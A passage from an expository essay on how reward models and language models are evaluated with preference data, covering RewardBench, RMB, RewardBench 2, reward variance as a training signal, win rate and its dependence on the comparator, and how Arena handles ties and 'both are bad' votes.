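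Random flips are also easier to detect than the mistakes real judges are likely to make. If a judge consistently overrates long answers, the mislabelled pairs all teach the policy to favour length. The loss on those pairs then falls, so a filter based on loss keeps them.

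## What chosen and rejected pairs measure when they are used as tests

Researchers also use preference pairs to test models. They usually measure a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. A wrong label lowers the measured accuracy of a reward model that ranks the pair correctly. Even with perfect labels, the pairs only test whether a model can tell a better response from a worse one. For language models, the usual measure is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to one from another model or from a fixed set of reference answers.

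### Ranking wrong answers perfectly

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither pairwise accuracy nor the loss used to train reward models. A reward model can therefore reach 100% accuracy even if its scores do not show whether any response is good.

This matters most when every response is poor. Suppose a language model answers a certain kind of question correctly 10% of the time, and a reward model picks the best of four samples. All four are wrong with probability $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. In those cases, even a reward model that ranks the samples perfectly can only return the least wrong answer. The table shows what four samples contain for models of different ability.

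| Chance that one answer is correct | None correct | Exactly one correct | Two or more correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 41% | 35% |
| 50% | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 3% | 97% |

If two answers were sampled at a time from the 10% model, 81% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers and 18% would contain one right and one wrong. A benchmark built only from right-over-wrong pairs therefore leaves out most of the pairs the reward model would have to score. Including wrong-over-wrong pairs gives credit for a skill that never produces a correct answer when the reward model is selecting responses, although it may help in training, as Yao and colleagues found. Neither kind of pair tests whether the reward model can tell when no answer in the batch is good enough. That requires a zero point, such as the one in Rho and Lee's model with an outside option.

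### From RewardBench to lists of responses

*RewardBench* (2024), which set the pattern for testing reward models, is a collection of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs reuse responses from two existing tests of chat models, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with labels that people checked by hand. Others pair working code with buggy code, test whether a model should refuse a request, or come from a set of examples designed to mislead a judge. "Chosen" therefore means correct in the code pairs, but only better than the rejected response in many of the chat pairs.

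RewardBench became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among the top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the quality of the language models trained using those reward models.

In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make a benchmark that predicts results better. They took about 3,200 prompts from real users and collected responses from 14 language models, ranging from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features of a good response, then scored every response on a five-point scale. Two responses with different scores could form a pair if the gap was below 2.5, a limit meant to keep out easy pairs. This produced more than 18,000 pairs. The rule sets no minimum score for the chosen response, so a pair scored 2 and 1 qualifies, as does one scored 5 and 4.

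Three annotators who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. On RewardBench pairs, the figures were 74.8% and 89.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, was the best reward model on the helpfulness pairs. It matched the labels 83.8% of the time, more often than the annotators did. Some of its score may therefore reflect tendencies it shares with GPT-4, though individual annotators also make mistakes.

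RMB also includes lists with one winner and at least two losers. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every loser, which is harder than judging a single pair. If a reward model gets each comparison right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes a list with two losers 64% of the time and one with three losers 51% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8% on helpfulness pairs but 70.5% on lists, and GPT-4o scored 81.5% and 63.9%.

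To see whether these scores predict anything, Zhou and colleagues had reward models pick the best of five responses and graded the picks on other benchmarks. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB tended to make better picks, and the lists generally predicted this better than the pairs did. RewardBench rankings correlated poorly with the results. Giving more weight to pairs on which two large language models voted consistently didn't improve the prediction. Zhou and colleagues didn't train any policies with reinforcement learning, so their evidence covers only selecting responses. Their paper and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* each introduced a competitor to RewardBench, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

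### One correct response among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing absolute quality. Most of its 1,865 cases contain one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with pairs. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. The responses came from 20 models and some human writers.

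| Subset (cases) | Chosen response | Rejected responses | How they checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | Accurate | Inaccurate, some on purpose | Two language models had to agree, with spot checks |
| Precise instructions (160) | Meets an added constraint | Break the constraint | Code, then by hand |
| Mathematics (183) | Correct | Incorrect | Majority vote among answers, then by hand |
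| Safety (450) | Declines the request | Comply with it | GPT-4o with a rubric, then by hand |
| Focus (495) | An ordinary answer | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | Checked the method, not every case |
| Ties (102) | Several correct answers | Incorrect answers | By hand |

In most of these subsets, the chosen response has passed a check on its own as well as beating the rejected response. For the precise instructions, Malik and colleagues also checked that meeting the constraint (such as avoiding the letter "u") hadn't made the response worse in other ways. The Focus subset is weaker evidence of absolute quality, because an ordinary answer can stay on topic and still be poor.

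The best reward model tested, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%, scoring 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. On average, reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

The Ties subset comes closest to testing the scores themselves. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good, and a reward model shouldn't score one much higher than the other. To do well, it has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a margin between correct and incorrect answers that is larger than the spread among the correct ones. But both conditions depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test judges that pick a single best response, leaves this subset out because it doesn't fit that format.

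Every case in RewardBench 2 also contains at least one correct response. If a language model is right 10% of the time, about two thirds of batches of four responses sampled from it would contain no correct response. A high score shows that a reward model can find a correct response when there is one, but not that it would reject a batch without any.

Malik and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark correlate strongly with results in best-of-N selection, but they describe the scores only as a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. A policy can do much worse if the reward model was built from a different family of language models than the policy, so picking the highest-scoring reward model doesn't guarantee a good result.

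### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference between selection and training. In best-of-N selection, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal because it ranks the candidates in their true order and so picks the best one. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the differences between scores matter as well as their order.

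The relevant quantity is reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model scores the responses that the policy is likely to write. For two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ from the policy, it equals

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the training signal hardly favours any of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}[r]^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}[r]$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. By this bound, cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long.

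Here is a small example with four possible responses. The true order from best to worst is C, A, B, D.

| Response | Policy's probability | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | 0.02 | 1 |
| A | 50% | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 49% | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | almost 0 | −1 | −0.02 |

Model 1 ranks all six possible pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks A and B in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 83%. Both models' scores span 1.02 points, but in model 1 nearly all of that range is the gap between the other responses and one that the policy never writes. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response, as in a lookup table, training with model 2 initially raises the probability of the best response about 70 times as fast as training with model 1.

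Razin and colleagues prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large, even if the faster reward model ranks almost every pair wrongly. Their proof assumes a lookup-table policy and exact gradients. It shows that such reward models exist, not that accuracy is generally harmful.

They also tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a public reward model as the gold model. They trained several proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing the gold model's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

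| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the true scores. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A combination of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, but these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

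Accuracy still matters over longer runs. With a proxy reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall through overoptimisation. The choice of responses used to measure accuracy also matters. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback responses but badly on the policy's own tended to train the policy poorly. Most benchmarks contain only other models' responses, so they can miss this problem.

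Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model depended on the language model being trained. They trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but it did not produce the largest gain in true reward because the reward model was inaccurate.

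### The case for win rate

A language model writes its own responses, so a set of stored pairs is a poor test of it. It could rank every stored pair correctly and still write something worse than either response. Win rate avoids this by judging what the model actually writes:

$$W(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\big[P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the comparator.

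Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the strongest case for win rate. They argue that a measure based on preference data alone should meet two requirements. For a single prompt with one response from the model and one from the comparator, it should rise with the probability that judges prefer the model's response. Across many prompts and response pairs, it should weight each case by how often it occurs. The only measures that meet both requirements are win rate, which averages the preference probabilities, and versions that apply an increasing function to each probability before averaging.

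Other common measures fail one of these requirements or need extra assumptions. Accuracy on stored pairs gives weight to responses the model may never write. Average reward works if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but they may not. The DPO loss can improve while win rate gets worse, because training can shift probability to bad responses outside the data. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rate to decide which version of a DPO-trained model to keep.

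Their result also shows how little preference data can establish, because every measure they allow needs a comparator, and the proof does not require that comparator to be good.

### Winning against a poor comparator

A model that wins 70% of the time against a poor comparator may be poor itself. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.85 in reward. If each model has a single reward, with zero marking the point where people accept half of its responses, people might accept most of the winning model's responses or few of them, depending on the comparator's reward.

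| Share of the comparator's responses that people accept | Share accepted for a model that beats it 70% of the time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 88% | 95% |

Comparing against a weak model also makes good models hard to tell apart. Two models that beat it 97% and 99% of the time look almost equal, but by the same formula the better one would beat the other about 75% of the time. Judges would need many more comparisons to detect this difference using the weak model than by comparing the two good models directly.

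The choice of comparator can change which model looks better. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, one policy has the highest win rate against every comparator. Without that assumption, the order can reverse. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, although judges prefer A to B.

Good reference answers can bring win rate closer to an absolute test. If every reference answer is acceptable, and the judge never prefers an unacceptable response to an acceptable one, then a model that wins 70% of the time must write acceptable responses at least 70% of the time. The share could be higher because its losing responses may be acceptable too. This works only if someone has checked the reference answers, because win rate doesn't measure whether they are acceptable.

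### Votes that both responses are bad

On Arena, the public comparison site, a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The last option is an absolute judgement of both responses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.8 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" received 17.0% of the votes and ties received 18.7%, so nearly half of the votes without a winner rated both responses as bad.

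Arena's ratings have no obvious place for such a complaint. Arena computes its scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which on its own covers only wins and losses. According to Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Arena's updating method treats a draw as a win and a loss at the same time. If the formula gives a model a probability $E$ of winning and the size of each update is η, its rating changes by

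$$\eta(1-E)+\eta(0-E)=\eta(1-2E).$$

In a draw, a model with a 75% chance of winning loses 0.5η, and its opponent gains the same amount. If "both are bad" counts as a draw, a visitor who chooses it raises the lower-rated model's rating. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, users complained that the "both are bad" and tie buttons had the same effect. Their complaints are weak evidence about Arena's code, but they fit how Tang and colleagues treat the votes.

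One user in the thread suggested counting "both are bad" as a loss to a hypothetical perfect AI. A response that is just good enough would be a more useful comparison, because even excellent responses would lose to a perfect one. That good-enough response is essentially Rho and Lee's outside option.

Arena also treats ties and "both are bad" votes alike when a conversation continues. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that two new models then take over. If the visitor chose a winner, both models receive the winning response as context. Otherwise, each receives the earlier response from its own side, so after a "both are bad" vote, both models have to continue from a response that the visitor has just rejected.

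Researchers who reuse the data can treat the votes differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* codes a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, loses 40 and gets 20 "both are bad" votes. It averages 0.4 with this coding and 0.5 if those votes count as ties. Comparing results therefore requires knowing which coding each one uses.

### What a draw means

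Tang and colleagues question whether a draw is evidence of two models' relative strength. They studied three Arena datasets, with 106,000 text conversations, 24,000 searches and 30,000 conversations about images. In each dataset, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. They went through the votes one at a time, predicting each result before using it to update the ratings, and then repeated this without updating after draws.

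Ignoring draws made the predictions more accurate by an average of 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system. These are relative gains, so most amount to about one percentage point or less. The test still included draws among the results to predict. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. They conclude that draws depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally good.

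This makes sense for ties, since two models can easily both get a simple question right. But the analysis counted ties and "both are bad" votes together as draws, and "both are bad" votes probably have a different cause. If harder prompts lead to fewer ties and more "both are bad" votes, the two trends could cancel out and make difficulty seem unimportant above the lowest level. Counting the two kinds of votes separately would show whether this happens.

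### Standards that rise over time

The meaning of "both are bad" also changes. Chen and colleagues assume that a voter has a minimum standard $t$ and rejects both responses when neither reaches it, so that

$$\text{both bad}\quad\text{if}\quad\max(q_a,q_b)<t,$$

where $q_a$ and $q_b$ are the qualities that the voter perceives. To see whether voters had become harder to please, they looked at 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed.

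For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People's absolute judgements became much harsher, but their comparisons hardly changed, since the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat in 2024.

Changes in who was voting don't explain this, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among repeat voters. The data identify voters by network address, though, so several people can count as one voter. The trend also persisted when Chen and colleagues accounted for the language, difficulty and subject of the prompts. But the data didn't include the text of the prompts, so the prompts may have become harder in ways these measures missed.

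Newer models were much better, but complaints across the site didn't fall. By the models' ratings, a typical model from August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. An absolute label therefore needs a date, and ideally people would also judge some fixed responses again in each period. When Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to correct for the rising standard, the average monthly trend fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

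Even if voters keep a steady standard, a model's share of "both are bad" votes depends on its opponents as well as its own quality. If its responses are acceptable half the time and its opponent's 90% of the time, both fail in 5% of comparisons, assuming the failures are independent. Against an opponent whose responses are also acceptable half the time, both fail in 25%. A fair test would give every model the same opponents and prompts, or ask voters whether each response is acceptable by itself.
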